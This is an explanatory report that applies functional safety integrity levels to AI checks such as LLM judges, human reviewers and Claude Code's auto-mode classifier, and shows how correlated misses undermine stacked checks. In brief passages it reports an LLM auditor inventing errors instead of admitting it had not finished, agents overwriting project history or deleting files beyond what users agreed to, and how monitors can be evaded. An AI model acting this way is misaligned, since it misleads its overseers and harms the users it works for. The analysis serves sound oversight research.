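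In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions, such as removing a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

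The models caught almost all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones. The 29% miss rate therefore depends partly on how difficult Litvak made the test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also reports detection by severity. The best systems found 82% of general errors in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine learning papers, but only 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones. Two openly available models trained specifically to review machine learning papers found under 3% of the errors in that field, so a model's description does not reliably indicate its miss rate.

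How many errors a model finds also depends on the instruction and the amount of text. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of 145 errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the manuscript. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), an LLM searched documents for planted errors and found 50% when given one document at a time, but 2.8% when given a large batch. The model invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, instead of reporting that it had not finished. If a hospital sent a whole day's lists to the judge together to save money, the judge could miss most of the errors and still produce a convincing report.

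Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes, which are closer to the hospital's documents. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where chance would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions. Even the first range overstates how well the judges would detect hallucinations in real use, where there is no correct version to compare with.

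Fox and colleagues explain the weakness much as Yin would, by arguing that the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look at. Different wording, majority votes and automatic prompt tuning made judges stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at telling notes with omissions from complete ones. Listing every fact in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note did help. With this method, the LLM judge compares the note with a record.

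| Method | Notes with omissions it missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One call that lists the facts and checks each | 63.1% | 6.2% |
| A separate check for each fact | 75.4% | 2.7% |

Neither method could detect that a fact had been removed from its proper place if the note restated it elsewhere. To see what these rates would mean in use, suppose that 15.4% of notes contain an omission, as *One note in three* (2026) found in a census of 565 notes from three commercial products. Among 1,000 notes, the single call would catch about 57 of the 154 with omissions and wrongly flag about 52 of the others. Nearly half of its alarms would be false, and 97 notes with omissions would still pass.

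### Judges of an agent's actions

Some LLM judges examine actions before an agent carries them out. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 328 records of agents doing something risky, such as deleting files without checking their importance. Every model recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when it was described in general terms, but the models missed between 11.6% and 39.6% of the risks when shown the actual records. Every record was risky, so a model that always raised the alarm would have scored perfectly, and the study gives no false alarm rate.

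Tang and colleagues then added a verifier that criticised each proposed action after another step had summarised it in general terms. Across eight models, the share of fully safe runs rose from a range of 4.9–25.6% to a range of 45.4–79.6%. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a summary can help a judge detect a danger it misses among the details.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more useful because it reports figures for both kinds of error. Claude Code is a coding agent that originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, an LLM decides instead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first blocked.

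| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, which makes the product bearable to use, but it also raises the miss rate on real actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

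The true miss rate on real actions may well be higher than 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a judge to notice too.

### People as a protection layer

A human reviewer can use the output, any source they have time to open, and their own knowledge. Reviewers can find errors that nobody foresaw, but they tend to miss plausible errors that take a search to uncover.

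Human reliability analysis treats a person as another component with a probability of failure. The draft annex to IEC 61511 gives a typical probability of 0.01 for a trained reviewer who is not under stress, which is at the strict end of SIL 1. It gives 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, which is only just low enough for the operator to count as a protection layer.

People come fairly close to the annex's figure for alarms when their only task is to find errors. The radiology review describes a study of 200 reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists missed 10.7% of the errors, attending physicians and residents missed 20.0%, and GPT-4, now an old model, missed 17.3%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1. People also seem to handle missing material better than LLM judges do. Fox and colleagues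 cite a separate study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors.

The closest real counterpart to the hospital's system is the one in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 of its drafts found six omissions and one draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the error. The omissions were probably minor, because the physicians left out the same items in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand for those cases.

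### Automation bias

Reviewers do much worse when an AI system has already suggested an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

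| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions were simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the figures do not predict how readers would behave with a real product.

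Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Its first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

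These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the whole loss came from the other three, the physicians' first-choice accuracy on those fell by about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. The trial does not provide a miss rate, but it suggests that 0.01 is a very optimistic figure for a trained reviewer who can see the AI's answer.

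The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. So a reviewer needs the source material rather than the model's reasons. For example, a pharmacist can check a draft better with the drug chart beside it than with the model's explanation of it.

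### Approving the same prompt all day

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. The approval rate doesn't measure how often users miss a harmful command, because most of the commands are harmless.

To measure how often reviewers miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's performance stayed the same throughout.

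Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison and does not report false alarms in this experiment. The testers also had less to lose than a developer working on their own project, which probably made them less careful. But the dangerous commands were obvious, unlike many real ones. Even if developers caught four times as many as the testers, they would still miss nearly half.

The annex's miss probability of 0.1 applies to an operator responding to process plant alarms, which are supposed to be rare and usually mean that something is wrong. Permission prompts come up dozens of times a day, and usually nothing is wrong. A deployer who takes credit for human approval should ask whether the reviewer's work is more like responding to alarms or to permission prompts. Giving reviewers fewer and weightier decisions may help. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code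 presents for a whole task, so they do seem to read them.

### Measured rates against the SIL bands

SIL 1 permits a miss rate from 1% to just under 10%, and SIL 2 from 0.1% to just under 1%. The table shows which band each measured rate falls in.

| Check | Errors in the test | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage | Synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 8.5% | SIL 1 |
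| Auto mode, both stages | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% | SIL 1 |
| Auto mode, first stage | Real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 8.5% | SIL 1 |
| Authorisation gate | Attacks, with 10% of records forged | 8.8% | Not given | SIL 1 |
| Senior radiologists | Planted errors in reports | 10.7% | Not given | None |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | Not given | None |
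| Best model in Tang and colleagues | Risky agent records | 11.6% | Not measured | None |
| Auto mode, both stages | Real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% | None |
| GPT-5.5, in Litvak | Planted errors in psychology papers | 29% | Not measured | None |
| Best judge in Fox and colleagues | Omissions from clinical notes | 63.1% | 6.2% | None |
| Paid testers | Dangerous commands | 86.4% | Not given | None |

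None of these checks reaches SIL 2. On some tasks, auto mode and the authorisation gate meet the numerical requirement for SIL 1, but not necessarily its other requirements. The lowest miss rate in the table is 13 times the hospital's limit of 0.137%.

The table omits format rules, tests and proofs because their miss rates depend on what they were written to cover. Simple software that compares fields with a record could plausibly reach SIL 2 or better for errors within its scope. The hospital would still have to show how many of its errors fall within that scope and how often the record is wrong.

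An error rate from one row of the table is a poor guide to the rate on any other task. Auto mode with both stages missed real actions three times as often as synthetic leaks, because judging the real actions depended on what the user had agreed to. Fox and colleagues found that none of the alarm thresholds they had set on their benchmark worked on notes from real products, so they had to recalibrate the judge. Yin's detector for unusual model behaviour looked promising in its first tests but raised false alarms on 92% of normal responses once the inputs were as varied as in real use.

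Error counts also depend on who does the counting. For the census in *One note in three*, AI systems proposed 13,678 candidate errors. After a filter for importance and a review by two AI models instructed to refute whatever they could, 618 remained. Omissions made up 23.1% of those 618, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by other people. A check that finds inventions well but omissions poorly would look much better against the census than against the audits.

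Another difficulty is that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over many categories, although some kinds are surely more common than others in published papers. Litvak considers a correction based on how often the systems catch each kind of planted error. If they catch only 10% of one kind, the correction assumes that there are ten times as many real errors of that kind as the systems find. This fails for kinds that the systems never catch, because they find no real errors to multiply.

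## When two checks miss the same errors

None of the measured checks reaches SIL 2 alone, so a deployer who needs fewer misses will want to combine two. Suppose the invented hospital has two checks that each miss 3.7% of wrong medication lists. If the second also misses 3.7% of the wrong lists that got past the first, the pair misses 3.7% × 3.7% = 0.137%, which is the permitted rate. If the second instead misses 40% of those lists, the pair misses about 1.5%, or about eleven times the permitted rate, and about 22 wrong lists a year reach patients instead of two. Testing the checks separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss only 3.7%.

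### Splitting one requirement into two

Functional safety standards let engineers replace one strong protection with two weaker ones, which ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. An engineer may split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements if each part of the design can meet the safety goal by itself and the parts are independent. The standard also allows a split into C and A, or into D and ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as zero, A as one, B as two, C as three and D as four, the parts add up to the original level.

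Two ASIL B parts are a fair substitute for one ASIL D part only if they are independent, meaning that a mistake that defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other. Two copies of the same program don't qualify, since they contain the same mistakes. The engineers must look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or an error in a shared specification, and for cascades, in which the failure of one part causes the other to fail. Even if the parts are independent, the split only allows each part to be developed less rigorously, and the ASIL D target for random hardware failures still applies to the two parts together.

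IEC 61508 gives less credit. Two independent elements, each developed with the rigour of a given SIL, can together count as at most one level higher.

The hospital's list was rated ASIL D because nobody had shown that patients would notice an error. With decomposition, the hospital could develop two checks to ASIL B each, but only after showing that the checks do not tend to miss errors in the same lists.

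### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers quantify this overlap with the beta factor (β), the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other channel for the same reason. For example, one cold night may freeze both pressure sensors on a vessel. Engineers use an annex to IEC 61508 to score a design on matters such as physical separation, diversity of technology, maintenance procedures and protection from heat and damp, then convert the score to β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for controllers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

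If each channel fails with probability *p*, a simple version of the calculation is:

Probability that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers coincidences. The table applies the formula to the hospital's two checks.

| β | Errors the pair misses | Multiple of the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.17% | 1.2 |
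| 10% | 0.48% | 3.5 |
| 39% | 1.5% | 11 |

In the last row, the second check misses 40% of the errors the first missed. The pair exceeds the limit even when β is 1%, the lowest value for sensors. The hospital also can't look up its own β, because the questionnaire for scoring it covers cables, sensors and maintenance crews, and no equivalent exists for checks on text.

### Why separately built programs fail together

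Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never spoke to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They define the difficulty of an input as the probability that a program fails on it, if we pick the program at random from all those that developers might have written. On an input of difficulty *d*, two separately written programs both fail with probability *d*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

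Probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains that the problem grows as difficulty varies more.

The hospital's figures fit this model without any common cause in the usual sense. Suppose that 90.75% of wrong lists have easy errors that both checks always catch, and that each check has a 40% chance of missing any of the other 9.25%, which are hard. Each check then misses 0.0925 × 0.4 = 3.7% of all wrong lists, and the pair misses 0.0925 × 0.4² = 1.48%. The checks work separately on every list, but the second misses 40% of what the first missed because only hard lists get past the first.

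Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the formula becomes:

Probability that both fail = mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. A comparison program may fail on a handwritten change to a drug chart that a pharmacist reads easily, while a tired pharmacist may overlook a missing tablet that the program always detects. Together, such a pair could miss fewer errors than independence predicts. It therefore helps to choose a second check that tends to miss different errors, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

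Each added check of the same kind helps less than the one before. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a chain of LLM checks that must all accept an answer. Each check removes the easier errors and leaves harder ones for the next. In one calculation, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. After five checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, but with the correlation included, 4.7% are. After ten checks, assuming independence understates the failures by a factor of about 3,000. If some errors fool every check of that kind, no number of checks will remove them. These results come from simulated checks, not measurements of real ones.

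### The experiment with 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in full in 1986. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

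Supporters of the method, known as N-version programming, attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work, and that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result shows that nobody should calculate the benefit of a second version by multiplying the versions' failure rates. It does not show that a second version is useless. Airbus flight computers and several railway signalling systems used diverse software for years without any reports of dangerous failures from software design faults.

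### How often language models share errors

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so one would expect their errors to overlap more than those of programmers in the 1980s, who had different teachers and habits.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

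| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess comes from the questions themselves. This hardly matters for a check, since a second model is likely to accept a tempting error. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also treated one model's answers as correct and graded other models against them. This method overrated models less accurate than the one used as the judge, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

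*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a more realistic task. Nine LLMs judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. The paper separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, based on how much their multiple-choice answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high scores. After allowing for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

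In one case reported by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They did not show that similarity causes judges to favour a model's answers, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it worse.

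Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

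### Stacked checks on an agent's actions

These studies measure shared wrong answers, but a hospital needs to know how often two checks let through the same error. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were LLM judges. The table counts an action as caught if the check blocked it or referred it to a person.

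| First check | Second check | Missed by the first | Also missed by the second | Second check's miss rate on all 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Claude Opus | 59 | 29 (49%) | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus | 95 | 49 (52%) | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku | 8 | 6 (75%) | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus | Text patterns | 59 | 7 (12%) | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | Text patterns | 95 | 10 (11%) | 13.4% |
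| GPT-5.5 | Text patterns | 8 | 2 (25%) | 13.4% |

If two checks were independent, the percentages in the fourth and fifth columns would be about the same. The text patterns fit this, except in the last row, which has too few cases to tell. For a second LLM judge, the miss rate rises to roughly five to seven times its usual level, so the hospital's invented 40% is optimistic for a pair of LLM judges.

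Haiku and Opus both missed the same 5.2% of the dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The text patterns are less accurate than Haiku, but they and Opus both missed only 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. A check's individual accuracy was a poor guide to its value in a pair. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the patterns missed fewer actions, but any three of the judges would already have stopped every dangerous action the patterns newly caught.

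The results depend on the type of action. The original patterns missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous cloud computing actions, a category they were not written to cover. Even if a check with that miss rate is fully independent, it lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other check misses. On a set of risky code snippets from another research team, the overlap between patterns and judges was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also notes that there are too few data to prove independence, and that nobody was trying to fool the checks. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that avoids all of them.

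### Multiplying guarantees across layers

There is a way to multiply probabilities without assuming independence, and a position paper from May 2026, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, builds its safety case on it. Its example is a care home robot that an LLM directs to visit residents and bring them water. One layer guarantees that the plan follows the instructions and the rules. Another guarantees that the robot works only in surroundings for which it is certified, and the last that its movements are safe. The paper multiplies conditional probabilities:

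Probability of a safe run = P(plan is sound) × P(surroundings are suitable, if the plan is sound) × P(movement is safe, if both hold)

With illustrative figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The formula is true whether or not the layers are independent.

The robot's case differs from the hospital's. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so each extra guarantee lowers the calculated probability that it is safe. A wrong medication list gets through only if both checks miss it, so an extra check can only reduce the number of misses. If the robot's layers tend to fail on the same runs, fewer runs fail in total, and assuming independence overstates the failure rate. When two checks tend to miss the same errors, the same assumption understates how many get through.

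For the robot's product to hold, somebody has to measure three things on real runs:

- how often the plan really is sound, by a standard other than the layer's own verdict;
- among the runs with a sound plan, how often the robot stays in suitable surroundings;
- among the runs where both hold, how often its movements are safe.

All three have to describe the same system, but the paper's illustrative figures contradict each other. Another exact formula, applied to the failure rates of the single layers and their assumed overlaps, gives 0.826 instead of 0.857, and the two results cannot both be right for one robot. The paper also presents a formula as a lower limit, but it gives 0.830, which is above 0.826. The formula is an upper limit, because it adds back the overlap between each pair of layers without correcting for runs on which all three layers fail. A deployer who relied on it as a lower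 limit could claim more safety than the data support. The paper's simplest lower limit, 0.77, is valid and needs only the three separate success rates.

The conditional probabilities are hard to measure in agent runs because each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent samples do not apply. The paper treats this as an open problem. A developer who replaces the model has to measure the probabilities again.

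The hospital's version of the formula is easier to use:

Errors the pair misses = errors the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

To measure the last factor, the hospital can run both checks on the same wrong lists. Out of 1,000 wrong lists, the first check would miss about 37, and the hospital would count how many of those the second catches. Han adds that the errors must come from the model whose outputs will be checked, because a check may be good at finding other errors and still miss the kinds this model tends to make.

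Without such a measurement, the hospital can safely assume only that the pair is no worse than its better member, as Eslamimehr (2026) proves in *SAGE*. It could then claim a miss rate no lower than 3.7% for the pair. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The hospital has a far less extreme target, so it can measure the pair directly instead of assuming independence.

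### Using a different model family

The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different teams, training data, sensors or types of AI. It does not specify how much credit each kind of diversity deserves, and it calls for developers to show by testing and simulation that redundant networks do not fail together.

There is good evidence that a model should not check its own text. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written that answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 24 pairs of different models from the same family with 108 pairs from different families. The more the checking model resembled the one that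 wrote the solution, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

Choosing two checking models from different companies seems to help much less. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found about as much overlap as between Anthropic's own models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other comparable pairs. They also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had announced any connection, so different brand names are weak evidence that two models are different.

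### Adding a check that is not a language model

Yang's text patterns are the best evidence for this remedy, since they reduced shared misses to about the level expected if the checks were independent, at least on the types of action they covered. *HALLMARK* (2026) provides less evidence. It describes a test in which two LLMs both missed 30 invented references, and it suggests looking such references up in an outside database. That is plausible, because a lookup does not depend on how convincing a reference seems, but the 30 misses do not show how many a lookup would catch.

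The hospital could pair an LLM judge with software that compares each list with the drug chart. The two work so differently that they should seldom miss the same error for the same reason. But if the chart is wrong and the judge also relies on it, both will pass the error. Suppose one wrong list in 200 has this cause. The pair would then miss at least 0.5% of errors, or about seven a year, even if both checks were otherwise perfect. Eslamimehr gives the general rule that better checks cannot meet a target if a common cause alone produces more misses than the target allows.

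### Giving the second check different information

A source other than the chart, such as the pharmacy's own records or a conversation with the patient, could reveal errors that can't be seen in the chart. This is probably the most useful remedy for the hospital's exception, but it has the least direct evidence to support it, and the studies of LLM checks measure something slightly different.

Han cites a finding by Tsui that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own work, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. How a text is presented to a model therefore affects which errors it catches. But *Verification Mirage* gave its models each answer in a fresh context without identifying the author, and they still accepted their own errors more readily, so a fresh context probably removes only part of the bias.

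Yang also compared the same judge with and without extra information. On the cloud computing actions, DeepSeek missed five dangerous actions when it was given only the action, and none when it was also given a human-written description. These descriptions often named the threat, so they partly gave the judge the answer. A pharmacist's note reading "dose looks too high" would help an LLM judge in the same way, but the judge would then depend on the pharmacist having noticed the error. To keep one check's misses from causing the other's, the hospital should give both checks the evidence they need and withhold each one's verdict from the other until both have finished.

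## Random faults, design faults and language model errors

The invented hospital's calculations use error rates, with the model getting 2% of its medication lists wrong and each check missing a share of those errors. Functional safety standards treat only some failures this way. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that the standards set a probability target for a whole safety function, but that engineers currently apply it only to random faults, such as a sticking valve. They treat a software mistake as systematic and try to prevent it through careful development instead of estimating how often it will occur. The hospital should therefore determine whether a language model's error is random or systematic before relying on a rate.

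The kind of failure matters more when a second LLM does the checking than when an LLM only drafts the list. Errors in the draft are demands on the check, which has to handle them whatever their cause, so the kind of failure matters mainly because it affects whether the error rate will still be 2% next month. Errors the second LLM misses are failures of the safety function itself, and the standards' separate rules for random and systematic failures apply to them directly.

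### Features of both kinds

Suppose a language model changes methotrexate dosing from weekly to daily. The error partly resembles a random fault, such as a sticking valve, and partly a design fault, such as a programming mistake.

| | Sticking valve | Programming mistake | Wrong line in a medication list |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | At a steady rate across many valves | Whenever the triggering condition occurs | At a steady rate across many similar patients |
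| What removes it | Repair or replacement | A change to the code | Further training, a new prompt or another model |
| What it violates | The valve's specification | The program's specification | Nothing that anyone wrote down for the model |

The last row causes the most trouble, because a failure normally means a departure from a specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, explains that developers of machine learning choose training data instead of writing down how the system should behave. As a result, nobody can trace a wrong output to the requirement it breaks.

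The hospital can still write a specification for the output, even though the model has none. For a medication list, "every drug, dose and frequency matches the drug chart" is enough to recognise most wrong lists. Narratives are harder to specify, because two doctors may disagree about whether a sentence is misleading. The error rate for narratives is undefined until they agree on what counts as an error.

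*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine learning is subject to both systematic and random errors. ISO 26262 considers only systematic errors in software, but the white paper points out that a learned model is statistical, and so is subject to random errors, and that measurement errors in its data also affect it. This argument mixes two meanings of "random error". In statistics the term means noise in a measurement, while in ISO 26262 it means a hardware failure at an unpredictable time. The argument shows that learned models make unpredictable errors, but it does not show that the rules for random hardware failures are suitable for them.

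### A fixed fault that random inputs set off

The two sets of features are compatible if the fault is fixed but the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) derives this for conventional software. If the inputs are random and the program's internal state changes with them, the program reaches a faulty state at random moments, usually with exponentially distributed times in between, as in hardware with a constant failure rate.

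The derivation assumes that the program has no source of randomness of its own, such as a random number generator. An LLM that draws its tokens by chance breaks this assumption, but the idea is easy to extend. For each input, let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong. In conventional software *p* is either 0 or 1, because the same input in the same state always gives the same output. In an LLM it can be anything in between. Either way:

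Error rate = average of *p* over the inputs the system receives

Models with the same average can behave very differently, as two extreme cases show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How its errors arise | It always fails on 2% of patients | It fails on every patient 2% of the time |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Two drafts for the same patient are both wrong | 2% of patients | 0.04% of patients |

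By drafting each list twice and looking for differences, the hospital could catch nearly all of model B's errors, but only those model A errors that came out differently the second time. Eckhardt and Lee applied the same calculation to separately written programs, which are replaced here by repeated runs of one model. To find out whether its own model is closer to A or B, the hospital can take the records behind some lists known to be wrong and have the model draft each list 20 more times.

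The formula also shows that an error rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. If the hospital starts using the model on a kidney ward, where patients take more drugs, the rate may rise even though the model has not changed.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* supports probability targets for components that learn from data. Some faults very probably remain in such a component, and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs trigger them. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose counting these errors toward the integrity level's limit on random failures. An LLM judge at SIL 1, for example, would be allowed to fail on just under 10% of demands. If its server were down for 1% of demands, the judge could miss about 9% of errors. Anthropic's two-stage judge for its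 coding agent missed 17% of the real actions that went too far, so it would exceed the limit even if its hardware never failed.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) opposes this approach, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. "Infeasible" is too strong here, because the hospital can count the model's errors, which occur four times a day. The second claim is sound, because a 2% error rate does not show whether the cause is a pair of similar drug names or an out-of-date drug chart. The hospital might be able to fix the chart in an afternoon, but only if someone looks for the cause as well as counting the errors.

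### Conventional software never had a failure rate either

A software engineer could reply that none of this is new. Failure rates never described conventional programs well either, yet industry has used such programs in safety systems for decades. Ladkin (2024) confirms in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is still controversial.

Developers of conventional software, however, can also offer evidence from tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, reviewing that code and testing its branches. Ladkin points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that engineers usually regard trained networks as black boxes. The paper is not about LLMs, but they are at least as hard to analyse as the smaller networks it considers. Because an LLM's design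 provides so little evidence, the case for an LLM has to rest mostly on its measured error rate.

The rate is also easier to measure for an LLM. A well-built shutdown program may run for years without a failure to count, whereas the hospital's model produces 1,460 wrong lists a year. The objection is therefore correct that conventional software lacks a usable rate, but it does not follow that an LLM lacks one.

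### Performance limits under ISO 21448

A car's camera system can overlook a pedestrian even when no part has broken and the software runs exactly as its developers wrote it. The car industry covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) explains that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with reasonably foreseeable misuse and functions that are not good enough for the situation. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, attributes the need for this standard to unpredictable surroundings, noisy sensors and machine learning with unpredictable results, in slides that use the fatal Uber crash in Arizona as a case study.

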